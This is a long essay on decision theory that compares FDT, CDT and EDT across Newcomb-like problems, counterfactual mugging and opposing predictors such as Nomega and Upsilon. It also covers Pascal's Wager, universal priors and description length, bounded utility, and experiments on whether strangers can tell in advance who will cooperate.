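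Once the rules allow such deception, anyone can construct the opposite problem, as commenters did in reply to the earlier tally of standard and inverse games. In the 2026 post's version, called Newcomb's Apology, a being called Omelette fills box B only for people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem. If predictors can also see which theory an agent uses, one can pay $1 million only to CDT agents and another only to FDT agents. The scores below are from the 2026 post, and the last column, added here, shows the difference.

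| Problem | FDT gets | CDT gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | +$999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Predictor who pays only CDT agents | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Predictor who pays only FDT agents | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |

The post gives each problem a weight, with the weights summing to one, and compares the theories by their weighted totals. Revenge and Apology are mirror images, so they should get equal weight, and so should the two predictors who pay according to the agent's theory. Those four problems then cancel out of the comparison. FDT's lead is $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem, or $199,800 if the five problems each have a weight of 0.2. The post concludes that only fair problems, in which nobody deceives the agent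 about which problem it is in, can favour one theory over another.

The size of FDT's lead depends heavily on the initial weight of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Newcomb's problem has a weight of 0.01, Revenge 0.26, Apology 0.25, and the two predictors who pay by theory 0.24 each. Newcomb's problem then adds $9,990 to FDT's lead, and the imbalance between Revenge and Apology subtracts $10,000. CDT ends up $10 ahead, although Revenge is only 4% more likely than Apology.

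The 2026 post defends the equal weights by comparing the space of all problems, with deception and favouritism allowed, to the setting of a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Preferring one method therefore requires a prior. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) starts from a similar observation, that for almost any pair of theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. It describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and concludes that higher average returns in Newcomb problems are a weak reason to favour EDT. The 2026 post instead keeps the comparison of returns and tries to rescue it with a weighting.

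It defends that weighting with an analogy. One can imagine a world in which torture victims secretly enjoy being tortured, but nobody takes up torture on that account, and one can equally imagine victims who only pretend to enjoy it. The analogy is a better reason to ignore far-fetched worlds than to weight them equally. People reject torture because they have abundant evidence that it hurts, and they would still reject it if nobody had ever imagined victims who pretend to enjoy it. Newcomb's problem has no comparable evidence in its favour. The post recognises this difficulty and finally turns to ordinary arrangements, such as an employer who hires only people she expects to work hard.

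A commenter objected to the first row of the table instead. By the post's own rules, the agent in Newcomb's problem knows that it might be the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even a CDT agent has a reason to take one box. With the usual sums, about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the simulation is enough, provided that the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. CDT would then get $1,000,000 as well, and FDT would lose its last advantage. According to *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, many defenders of FDT justify one-boxing in the same way. The argument threatens the claim that FDT beats CDT, but not the claim that one-boxing pays, and it does not apply to a predictor who relies on psychology instead of simulation.

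### Tiny differences and large stakes

The participant who proposed the duals was somewhat uneasy about cases where the symmetry is not exact, because they could not prove that extremely small probabilities would not outweigh everything else, especially when the stakes are high.

The formula for a pair of duals shows that even a tiny difference in their probabilities can outweigh Omega. Suppose the prior gives Omega one chance in a million. Being ready to pay is then worth $47.50 divided by a million, or less than a hundredth of a cent. Now take a being and its dual whose probabilities differ by one in a trillion. If the being's two possible actions differ in value by more than $47.5 million, that pair outweighs Omega. With a larger prize, an even smaller difference in probability would be enough. So it isn't enough to say that a being and its dual are "about as likely" as each other, unless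 something also limits the prizes.

Commenters on the 2026 post ran into the same problem in an example with two games. Mini Newcomb has $1 in box A and $1,000 in box B. Bloody Revenge has $1 million in box A and $1 billion in box B, but the billion is there only for agents who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. An FDT agent that gives the two games equal weight will two-box in Mini Newcomb, because one-boxing would gain it $999 there but lose it $1 billion in Bloody Revenge. It should two-box even if Mini Newcomb is 900,000 times as common as Bloody Revenge. Adding a "Bloody Apology" game that paid the billion to one-boxers would restore the original advice to one-box, but if all three games were about equally common, the weights of Revenge and Apology would have to agree to about one part in a million.

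The commenter who gave the example concluded that a theory has no answer to Mini Newcomb in isolation, only for a given set of problems with given weights. Another commenter asked why an AI should assume that its prior over problems is accurate, and saw little point in a decision theory that needs this assumption. The prior's accuracy does not matter by Demski's standard, which is expected value under the agent's own prior, but it does matter if the claim is that one-boxers will end up richer.

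Probability theory does not require a prior to give a being and its opposite equal weight. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint might intend to shoot only the people who hand it over, but anyone who knows what robbers usually want gives that possibility much less weight than the stated threat. Nobody has such knowledge about Upsilon and anti-Upsilon, and equal weights are a reasonable way to express that, even if one being is actually more common than the other. If an agent is as likely to be wrong in one direction as in the other, the errors offset each other in its expected value.

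But this kind of balance holds only if the agent has no reason to lean either way. A slight suspicion that powerful beings prefer cooperative people would upset it, as would a slight suspicion that they enjoy exploiting such people. If the stakes are large, either suspicion could outweigh Omega. The duality argument doesn't establish which suspicion is better founded, so an asymmetry could just as easily strengthen the case for cooperation as destroy it.

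### The older dispute about rival gods

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should wager on God because belief requires a finite sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. On the usual reading, even a small probability that God exists gives belief an infinite expected value. Pasternack's paper *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* examines the best-known reply, that the same calculation supports devotion to any other god who might offer the same reward. One of the rival gods in *Pascal's Mugging*, a forum post on tiny probabilities of vast gains, is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven.

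Rival gods do not need to be equally probable for this objection to work. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so a god who is a trillion times less likely than Pascal's produces the same expected value. The post on the mugging calls infinities "featureless and blank". The defender who expected Upsilon and its opposite to cancel as rival gods do relied on a result that depends on infinite rewards. Upsilon offers $2 million, and if it is a trillion times less likely than Omega, an agent can ignore it. With finite sums, cancellation requires the probabilities to be nearly equal.

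The rest of *Pascal's Mugging* replaces the infinite reward with a finite but enormous one and imagines an AI that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the AI hands over five dollars. A few symbols can describe a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the threat can grow much faster than a prior based on simplicity shrinks. The stranger might instead kill only if the AI pays. Unless the two possibilities have almost exactly the same probability, the small difference between them decides what the AI does. This is the same worry as with duals, but about lives instead of dollars. Agents with bounded utility can escape it in both cases.

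Another commenter in the 2010 thread said that Upsilon reminded them of Pascal's Wager. Upsilon's inventor replied that Newcomb's problem should remind them of it just as much, with Upsilon as the rival god who refutes it. Both sides of the argument about predictors can therefore use the many-gods objection, one against Upsilon and the other against Omega.

Defenders of the Wager have tried to show that some gods deserve more weight than others. Pasternack focuses on Jeff Jordan's appeal to tradition, which gives more weight to gods with an established following than to gods philosophers invent for argument's sake. Neither Omega nor Upsilon has a tradition behind it, though people who keep their word do meet others who can tell that they will.

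In a 1989 defence of the Wager, William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals, because its perfection implies the other traditional attributes, while each attribute of a god with peculiar tastes has to be specified separately. This argument works better against Upsilon than against the Professor God. The Professor God's rule is as short as the one Pascal had in mind, but nobody can state Upsilon's rule without also describing Omega's game.

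## Whether Omega is simpler to describe than its opponents

A commenter on the 2020 post about Nomega applied the same kind of argument to predictors, saying that a being whose rule refers to Omega's game takes longer to describe than Omega and is therefore less probable. The argument needs a way to turn the length of a description into a probability.

### From length to probability

The Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two short Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes about 20 characters. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and it takes about 65 because it has to count. Neth does not claim that either program is the shortest possible, but the second task clearly needs more instructions.

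A toy language with four programs shows how lengths become probabilities: 0 prints endless zeros, 10 prints ten zeros and then ones, 110 prints endless ones, and 111 prints alternating zeros and ones. No program is the beginning of another, so a machine reading one digit at a time can detect when a program has ended. If the digits come from tosses of a fair coin, the machine runs the first program with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/8 each. A program of *n* bits has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. Someone who then sees ten zeros can rule out the last two programs. The first is still twice as likely as the second, so the chance of an eleventh zero is two in three.

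Ray Solomonoff extended this idea in 1964 to universal languages, which can run any program written in any other language, given a suitable translator. The result is the universal prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) restates it with a weight of 1/2ⁿ for each input of *n* bits. Neth points out that the prior also favours outputs that many programs produce, because it adds up those programs' weights.

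*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a universal prior for agents, in which each program is an environment that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Omega and Nomega would both be parts of such programs. No algorithm can compute description lengths in general, so every length in this debate is a guess.

### The cost of mentioning Omega

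The commenter first supposed that Omega and Nomega each take 1,000 bits to describe. But Nomega could base its payments on what the agent would do in any world, so a complete description must also specify which one. The commenter allowed another 1,000 bits to specify the world with Omega in it. On these figures, a Nomega that bases its payments on that world takes 2,000 bits to describe and has 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of Omega's weight.

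This sum counts some parts twice. Both beings need to forecast the same person, for example, so one description of a forecaster can serve for both. The commenter saw that someone might define Nomega from the start as a being that interferes with Omega, and guessed that this would still take several hundred extra bits. Later in the exchange, the commenter used a figure of 100.

Even 100 bits is probably too high. When the coin lands heads, Omega has to forecast how the agent would have answered the request on tails. Nomega makes the same forecast and pays for the opposite answer, so Omega's description already contains most of what Nomega's needs. Omega's description contains a rule and an instruction to carry it out, while Nomega's quotes the same rule and adds an instruction to reward people who would refuse the request in it. The second instruction is longer, but perhaps by only ten or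 twenty bits.

But a small surplus is enough. The table shows the expected values in counterfactual mugging for an agent that will meet exactly one of the two beings.

| Extra bits for Nomega | Nomegas per Omega | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $3,300 | $3,333 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $3,960 | $2,000 |
| 10 | about 0.001 | $4,945 | $10 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | $4,950 | practically $0 |

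Paying is the better policy only if the odds of Nomega relative to Omega are below 0.495. If Nomega's description is one bit longer than Omega's, the odds are 0.5, which is slightly too high. That extra bit halves Nomega's weight, but Omega pays only on heads, which halves its average prize. The two effects would cancel exactly if Omega charged nothing, so the $100 fee makes refusing slightly better. Two extra bits are enough to make paying better.

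The post's author objected that Nomega need not simulate Omega's world, since people can often predict what a program will do without running it. The commenter replied that any reasoning about the agent's behaviour in that world would count. The commenter is right, because the universal prior penalises long descriptions and ignores how much computing they require.

The author objected that seeing tails would then be a reason to disregard heads. The commenter answered that heads and tails have equal weight in the prior, while Nomega's weight is far smaller. This answer improves on the earlier defences of paying, because with a surplus of two bits or more, an agent that ignores both Omega's arrival and the coin still pays. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, Paul thought muggers more likely than anti-muggers but did not give a reason, and this answer supplies one.

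### Liars

Nomega's description is longer than Omega's because it has to quote a game other than its own, which a lying Omega doesn't have to do. One such impostor recites Omega's rule but gives the prize to people who would refuse to pay. If Omega's description includes an instruction to announce its rule, the impostor's might include an instruction to announce the reverse of its rule, adding one bit or a few. At Nesov's stakes, one extra bit is enough to favor paying: if the impostor tosses a coin as Omega does, paying breaks even when the odds of the impostor against Omega are 0.980, and the extra bit lowers those odds to 0.5.

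An ordinary fraud is more troublesome. It always reports tails, takes the $100 and never pays anybody, so it needs neither a coin nor a forecaster. Its description is probably shorter than Omega's, in which case the universal prior favours it. A payer loses only $100 per visit from a fraud, so paying remains worthwhile until a fraud is 49.5 times as likely as Omega. But if leaving out the forecaster saves six bits, the prior makes the fraud 64 times as likely, and the agent should refuse.

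The same conversion from odds to bits works for the opponents in earlier problems.

| Opponent | Break-even odds | Cooperation pays if the opponent's description is |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Newcomb predictor | 0.999 | at least 1 bit longer |
| Reversing impostor | 0.980 | at least 1 bit longer |
| Upsilon | just under 0.5 | at least 2 bits longer |
| Nomega | 0.495 | at least 2 bits longer |
| Fraud who always reports tails | 49.5 | no more than 5 bits shorter |
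| Liar who never fills box B | 999 | no more than 9 bits shorter |

One possible reply is that a speaker's word is evidence of what he will do. Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* argued about this for the stranger who threatens to kill unless he gets five dollars. One asked why refusing should make the killings any more likely than paying. Another answered that the stranger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that the stranger claims not to be an ordinary person. If that is true, experience with people may not apply to him, and if it is false, he has already lied for profit. The reply was that his word would be weaker evidence than usual, but still better than none. Weak evidence is enough to justify paying if the impostors are ordinary frauds, since paying breaks even when about one such visitor in fifty is honest. If the impostors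 would do the opposite of what they say, slightly more than half of the visitors would have to be honest.

A better reply is that the agent should pay only if it can confirm, with the people concerned, that this visitor has paid out as promised many times before. An updateless agent can adopt that policy, which protects it from frauds who have never paid anyone. The remaining liars kept their word on every earlier visit and break it on this one. Their descriptions have to specify when they switch, as does the program that prints ten zeros and then ones, so they are longer than an honest Omega's. But this reply works only if Omega has a history, and Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest without giving it one.

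### The choice of language

Ten zeros followed by ones is more complex than endless zeros in an ordinary programming language, but some universal language has a short command for ten zeros followed by ones and needs a long program to print endless zeros. Neth calls such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things already observed and to blue things not yet observed. Neth sees nothing in the theory itself that rules gruesome languages out.

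Theorists usually reply that if a translator from each language to the other takes at most *c* bits, switching languages changes the length of any description by no more than *c*. But the gap between two descriptions can change by 2*c*, since one may grow while the other shrinks. If Omega has a 100-bit advantage in one language, it is therefore guaranteed to keep the necessary two bits in the other only if *c* is 49 or less. Translators between everyday programming languages are thousands of bits long. Young likewise notes that a poor choice of universal machine can make the bounds on prediction errors arbitrarily large.

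A second standard reply is that evidence eventually outweighs the choice of language. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice matters only for short sequences of data, and one can reduce the problem by putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, in front of the sequence. An updateless agent could do something similar by building scientific knowledge into its prior before choosing a policy. This would help with claims that science bears on. But the hypotheses that Omega is about to appear and that Nomega is about to appear can agree about everything observed so far, and past data then cannot change their relative weight. Neth adds that real agents cannot compute the prior and have to approximate it, and that different computable approximations do not always converge, however much data they receive.

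Leike and Hutter prove that the problem is worse for agents that act than for those that only predict. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under a universal prior, with rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, such as always refusing Omega, they define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Their "dogmatic prior" puts half its weight on this environment and a small share on the ordinary mixture. It still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

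Suppose the ordinary mixture's share is 0.005. While the agent follows the chosen policy, the ordinary mixture and the punishing environment always produce the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence against the punishing environment. Its credence in that environment stays at about 99%, so deviating can be worth at most about 0.0099. The agent will therefore refuse Omega forever unless refusing has an expected reward of 0.01 or less under the ordinary mixture. Someone who wanted the agent to pay could build the opposite prior just as easily.

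A second construction, the indifference prior, is relevant to pairing each being with its dual. Leike and Hutter put *m* extra digits in front of every program, and each digit either reverses the agent's action at one step or leaves it alone. Every environment then has equally long versions in which the two possible actions are swapped. If the agent cares only about the first *m* steps, every policy has the same expected value. Opposites cancel exactly under this prior, including Omega and its opposite, so paying is worth no more than refusing.

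Both priors are contrived, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends treating the languages behind them as unnatural. One could exclude these languages by requiring a short translator to some reference language, but the same work notes that someone must then choose the reference language.

The best defence of the argument depends on the particular beings involved. A command that abbreviates Omega's game also shortens Nomega's description, because that description includes the game. To make Nomega simpler than Omega, a language would need a command for Nomega's entire rule and no comparable command for Omega's. People design languages like that only to make this kind of point. Omega therefore seems simpler than Nomega in any language chosen for another purpose, although the size of the difference could vary a great deal.

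### Prizes that outgrow the penalty

The size of Omega's lead in simplicity starts to matter when Nomega's prize is larger. Writing out 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 bits, but the instruction "multiply by 2 to the power 100" takes only about a dozen, seven of them for the number 100 itself. A Nomega whose description is 100 bits longer than Omega's can therefore multiply its $10,000 by 2¹⁰⁰ by adding about 12 bits, for a total of about 112 extra bits. That makes up for almost all of the disadvantage, but not all. With a multiplier of 2¹²⁰, which takes about as many bits to write, its prize is worth $2.56 million after the discount for length, compared with Omega's $4,950.

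Yes-mega, who rewards people who would pay Omega, can raise its prize with just as little added to its description. So larger prizes do not automatically favour refusing, but they do stop the calculation from giving an answer. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves this for agents whose utility is computable, depends on what they perceive and has no upper or lower limit. The proof uses a function that eventually outgrows every computable function to pick out a sequence of environments, infinitely many of which have a utility greater than one divided by their probability. Each of those adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum never settles on a finite value. The same happens with negative utilities, so the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

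The simplest remedy de Blanc suggests is to bound utility. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved, for a simpler kind of environment, that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Convergence alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of a utility function that has no best policy, and requires utility to be continuous to exclude such cases.

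A limit on how much a prize can be worth doesn't always make it right to pay Omega. If Nomega's description is *k* bits longer, including the bits needed to specify the prize, paying is better only if the largest possible prize is worth less than $4,950 × 2ᵏ. If *k* is 100, that threshold is about $6 × 10³³, and most people wouldn't value any prize that highly. If *k* is 10, it is about $5 million, and many people would value their own life, or a stranger's, at more than that. If *k* is only ten or twenty, as seems likely, an agent with such a limit may still have to take a generous Nomega seriously.

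A limit on utility also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, contrast "reckless" theories, which let tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh any modest certainty, with "timid" ones. A timid agent will at some point turn down a vastly greater gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Both kinds of theory conflict with some very plausible principles, and a bounded utility function is timid near its limit.

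In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, as well as those that take long to describe. This would make it less probable that a being has 2¹²⁰ dollars' worth of anything to hand out, at least if the computation has to include the prize. Yudkowsky doubted that reality obeys such a rule. The rule would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than real galaxies.

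### Opponents in large numbers

The table of extra bits compares Omega with a single Nomega, but the universal prior includes every variant that anyone could program. Suppose one Nomega needs two extra bits, another needs three, another four, and so on. None of them alone reaches the break-even odds of 0.495, but their combined weight is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or half of Omega's, which is just above break-even.

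If the shortest Nomega needs ten extra bits, the same series adds up to only 1/512. Longer variants may also be more numerous, but there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ ways to add 100 bits to Omega's description, and about half of them would have to describe Nomegas before Nomegas of that length could outweigh Omega. Most additions would describe irrelevant details, such as the colour of Omega's hat. Changing a word or two in the description of a Nomega also usually gives a Yes-mega of about the same length. At Nesov's stakes, paying remains the better policy unless Nomegas outweigh Yes-megas by more than 0.495 times the weight of Omega.

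Lizard World is a different kind of opponent because its description never mentions Omega. The lizards reward everyone who updates on evidence, so describing them takes no extra bits to specify Omega's game. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski doubts that a preference for simplicity would do much to exclude them. He adds that giving a UDT agent feedback about its expectations would not solve the problem, because feedback does not change the prior weight.

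Demski also points out that the lizards might reward behaviour on many worlds, in which case their description would not need to single out Earth. His best reply is that a bounded utility function would then have to spread the reward over all those worlds, leaving less to influence what an agent does on Earth. Another reply is that the anti-lizard worlds, which punish updating, should be about as easy to describe.

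If neither reply worked, the better policy would depend on the lengths of the two descriptions. If Lizard World's description were ten bits longer than that of Omega's world, the lizards would have to offer more than about $5 million to make refusing the better policy. If it were ten bits shorter, $5 would be enough. Nobody knows which description is shorter, because nobody has written either one as a program.

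Simplicity favours Omega over Nomega, Upsilon and the inverse predictor, because their rules all refer to a game other than their own. This assumes that the language has no special command for such beings, that prizes are capped low enough for the number of extra bits, and that hostile observers do not greatly outnumber friendly ones. Simplicity does not favour Omega over the lizards, and it probably favours the ordinary fraud over Omega.

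## Newcomb's Revenge and how often people are predicted in ordinary life

Nobody can compute a description length, but we can ask which kinds of predictor people actually meet. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz doubted that these predictors favour one-boxers. He noticed that many of his students one-box because they think committing to one box makes a full box likely, which has nothing to do with EDT. Schwarz calls this binding: the agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Nobody disputes that people who hear of the game before the prediction should bind themselves if they can. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks everyone should do so in advance, in case they ever face the game. The usual argument is that a readiness to one-box makes a difference only in Newcomb problems, where it pays.

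Schwarz rejects that premise with an example called Newcomb's Revenge. In it, a demon follows the rule of the inverse Newcomb problem and fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers again leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Being a one-boxer therefore pays more only if Revenge makes up less than 999/1,999 (about 49.97%) of the cases an agent will face.

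Schwarz finds neither case more far-fetched than the other and concludes that nobody can tell which disposition does better without more information about the world. The 2026 reply that pairs Revenge with an equally likely Newcomb's Apology also relies on this lack of information.

### Lewis's proof and the poor one-boxers

Newcomb's Revenge also bears on an older dispute. One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis, a two-boxer, made the title of a 1981 paper. He answered that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. To persuade one-boxers that this could happen to anyone, he imagined a predictor who announces a new policy of leaving the million only for people about to make whichever choice EDT forbids.

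Lewis found that a predictor cannot enrich people for defying EDT if she announces this in advance and they believe her. Making the choice EDT forbids would then be strong evidence of getting the million, so EDT would recommend it. For example, if EDT forbids one-boxing, one-boxers find the million, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The same contradiction follows if EDT forbids two-boxing. Lewis allowed that a predictor can enrich people who defy EDT if she takes them by surprise. He also conceded that the debate is a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently keep treating wealth as a sign of rationality.

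Lewis's proof concerns a predictor who rewards a choice in the problem at hand. It doesn't apply to Revenge, where the demon pays for conduct in a different problem. Ten years earlier, Schwarz had tried another way to avoid the proof in *Poor one-boxers* (2012), which calls Lewis's result a conjecture. In his example, a pensioner cares only about the money he can spend today. Every morning he receives $1,000 if he took two boxes the day before and $100 if he took one. A psychologist who is right 99% of the time then offers him a small Newcomb problem. The transparent box contains $10, and the opaque box contains $100 if she predicted that he would take only that box.

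By the time he chooses, the pensioner has already received the morning's payment, and he does not care about tomorrow's, so EDT recommends taking one box. He has $200 to spend on most days, while a CDT pensioner has $1,010. Here two-boxers can ask one-boxers why they aren't rich, but Schwarz thinks this is as unfair as when one-boxers ask two-boxers.

The story is a stronger objection to EDT than to one-boxing. An updateless agent would see that the policy it follows today also determined what it did yesterday, so it would take both boxes. A pensioner who cared at all about tomorrow would also take both boxes, whatever decision theory he accepted.

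In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells objects to all such comparisons of wealth unless everyone starts with the same opportunities. In his Bluecomb case, an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers end up far richer, but they would have been even richer if they had taken both.

Wells then builds a case in which the EDT and CDT agents have equal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor switches a light on or off depending partly on the box's contents and partly on what she predicts the agent will do. An EDT agent who sees the light will pay whether it is on or off, because paying is then evidence that the box holds the cheque. She knows this, so she gives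 up $2,000 beforehand to avoid looking, and then takes the box free. She loses $1,000 a round on average, while the CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box free anyway and gains $1,000, so EDT again does worse. An FDT agent has no reason to pay, since its decision doesn't affect the coin.

Such averages can also depend on payoffs that are irrelevant to the disputed choice. In the signalling game that Weatherson uses against EDT, an EDT agent averages 42 units and a follower of one causal theory averages 127. The causal theorist leads because of a single payoff of 400. If it were below 60, the EDT agent would have the higher average, even though the two theories disagree only about what to do when that payoff is no longer available.

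Causal theorists have also proposed a different measure. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that rational people are the ones who create wealth in the long run, whether or not they end up with the most. MacAskill objected that the rival theories disagree about what "expected utility" means, and Bentham's Bulldog explained in 2026 that each theory gets the most utility by its own measure. CDT does if one counts what acts cause, EDT if one counts what they are evidence for, and FDT if one counts whatever follows from the output of the agent's algorithm.

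The argument is sound as a claim about rationality. We can still compare how much money different dispositions earn, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that something like FDT might describe the dispositions worth having, "depending on how the world is".

### The driver who wants her fare

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people play Newcomb-like games with one another all the time but rarely meet Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz was right to call the person who runs Revenge a demon, whereas every day people offer others power, or make themselves vulnerable to them, based on a judgement of character.

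The commenter relied on *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (Soares 2014). Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, calls a situation Newcomblike whenever knowledge of what somebody will decide leaks out through a channel they do not control, such as their face, posture or tone of voice, and other people act on it. The knowledge need not be accurate, as long as a person who was going to act differently would have leaked something different. Soares adds that people rarely hire someone, choose a flatmate or make a business deal without getting to know the other person first.

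His worked example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets a job worth $100,000 however he behaves in the interview. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if he is timid and suffers $10 worth of ridicule if he is bold. Once the interview has begun, being timid can't lose him the job and might save him $10, so a CDT agent is timid. But candidates seem shy if they are going to be timid and confident if they are going to be bold, so the CDT agent doesn't get the job. With these amounts, being bold has the higher expected value even if how a candidate seems matches how he behaves only slightly more than half the time.

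Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to the argument about cooperation. Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the dying traveller and that the driver wants $1,000 on arrival. If she judges correctly with probability *p*, the two dispositions are worth:

- ready to pay: *p* × $999,000
- ready to refuse: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

At 99% accuracy, the payer expects $989,010 and the refuser $10,000. The payer does better whenever *p* is above 50.03%, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than chance. A higher fare requires more accuracy. If she asked for half of what the rescue is worth, being disposed to pay would be better only if she were right more than two times in three.

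The driver also has a motive that the predictors in both of Schwarz's cases lack, since she wants her fare. Newcomb's predictor and the demon give away a million dollars for no apparent reason, which is why it is hard to call either more far-fetched than the other. A reversed driver, who rescued only people she expected to cheat her, would lose $1,000 every time she judged correctly, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that. The best reason to expect predictors to reward cooperation is therefore that they often profit from dealing with cooperative people, and Schwarz's comparison of two demons does not address it.

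Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, another of Schwarz's posts, discusses Arif Ahmed, who has written a book defending EDT. Ahmed examined the supposed real-life examples and accepted only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Schwarz thinks realistic examples are easier to construct, because a person only has to *believe* that someone has predicted them. His example uses a pill that prevents new memories for a few minutes. The experimenter tells subjects that they faced the same two boxes yesterday, and that the opaque one now holds $1,000 if they took only that box then. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that this was true. With $10 in the other box, EDT recommends one-boxing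 at any confidence above 50.5%. This example shows that Newcomb problems are possible, but the commenter needed them to be frequent.

### Reputation and conscience

Most trust in ordinary life grows out of dealings that both sides expect to continue, and CDT agents cooperate in them too. Suppose two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If one defection would end all cooperation, defecting brings 3 now and 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. A CDT agent then cooperates if the chance of another round is always at least one half. Her cooperation causes her partner to keep cooperating, so she doesn't need to think about predictors.

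According to Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), standard theories in both economics and biology imply that whether people expect to meet again should make a crucial difference. Soares grants that people commonly trace reputation systems and the sense of honour to repeated dealings in small tribes, and that one can argue that CDT handles repeated dealings well enough, though he partly disagrees. But he argues that the same habits also work when people meet only once.

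A reply to the commenter, apparently by Schwarz, argued that problems like the hitchhiker's may be common if utility is just money or years in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, the person they are dealing with, their reputation and punishing unfair offers. If the traveller would rather lose $1,000 than cheat the woman who saved his life, then paying has the better consequences by his own values, and CDT recommends it.

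In experiments, people cooperate even when they have no prospect of meeting again. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play the game once. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as the experimenters raised the payoff from mutual cooperation. This fits Schwarz's account, since a preference for fair dealing should prevail more often when mutual cooperation pays more. It also fits other accounts. People may never fully believe that a meeting is the last one, and other experimenters have found that even pictures of eyes make players more generous.

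These replies weaken the claim that ordinary life rewards FDT agents over CDT agents. They do much less to weaken the claim that it rewards cooperative people over uncooperative ones, which is the claim that matters for the relative number of predictors and anti-predictors. A CDT agent with a conscience collects the same rewards as an FDT agent without one, but a CDT agent who cares only about money does not, at least where other people can tell what he is like.

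### How well strangers read each other

Psychologists have tested whether people can judge if a stranger will cooperate with them. In the usual experiment, strangers talk, play a Prisoner's Dilemma and guess what their partners chose. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) pooled six such studies with about 700 students. The students talked for 10 to 30 minutes and knew that the game was coming, so those planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The odds that a player expected cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). A player who misjudged cooperators and defectors at the same rate would therefore be right about 60% of the time. One of the six studies found no ability to judge partners' choices.

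The result depends on warning players about the game before they talk. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, let groups of three students chat for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The players guessed right 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108. Strangers who watched the conversations on video did little better. Once the analysis controlled for the player's own choice, players expected *more* cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring callousness and manipulation, which is further evidence against the theory that people can recognise honesty. Ordinary first meetings seem more like this experiment than like the ones with a warning, although a hitchhiker asking for a lift knows what is at stake.

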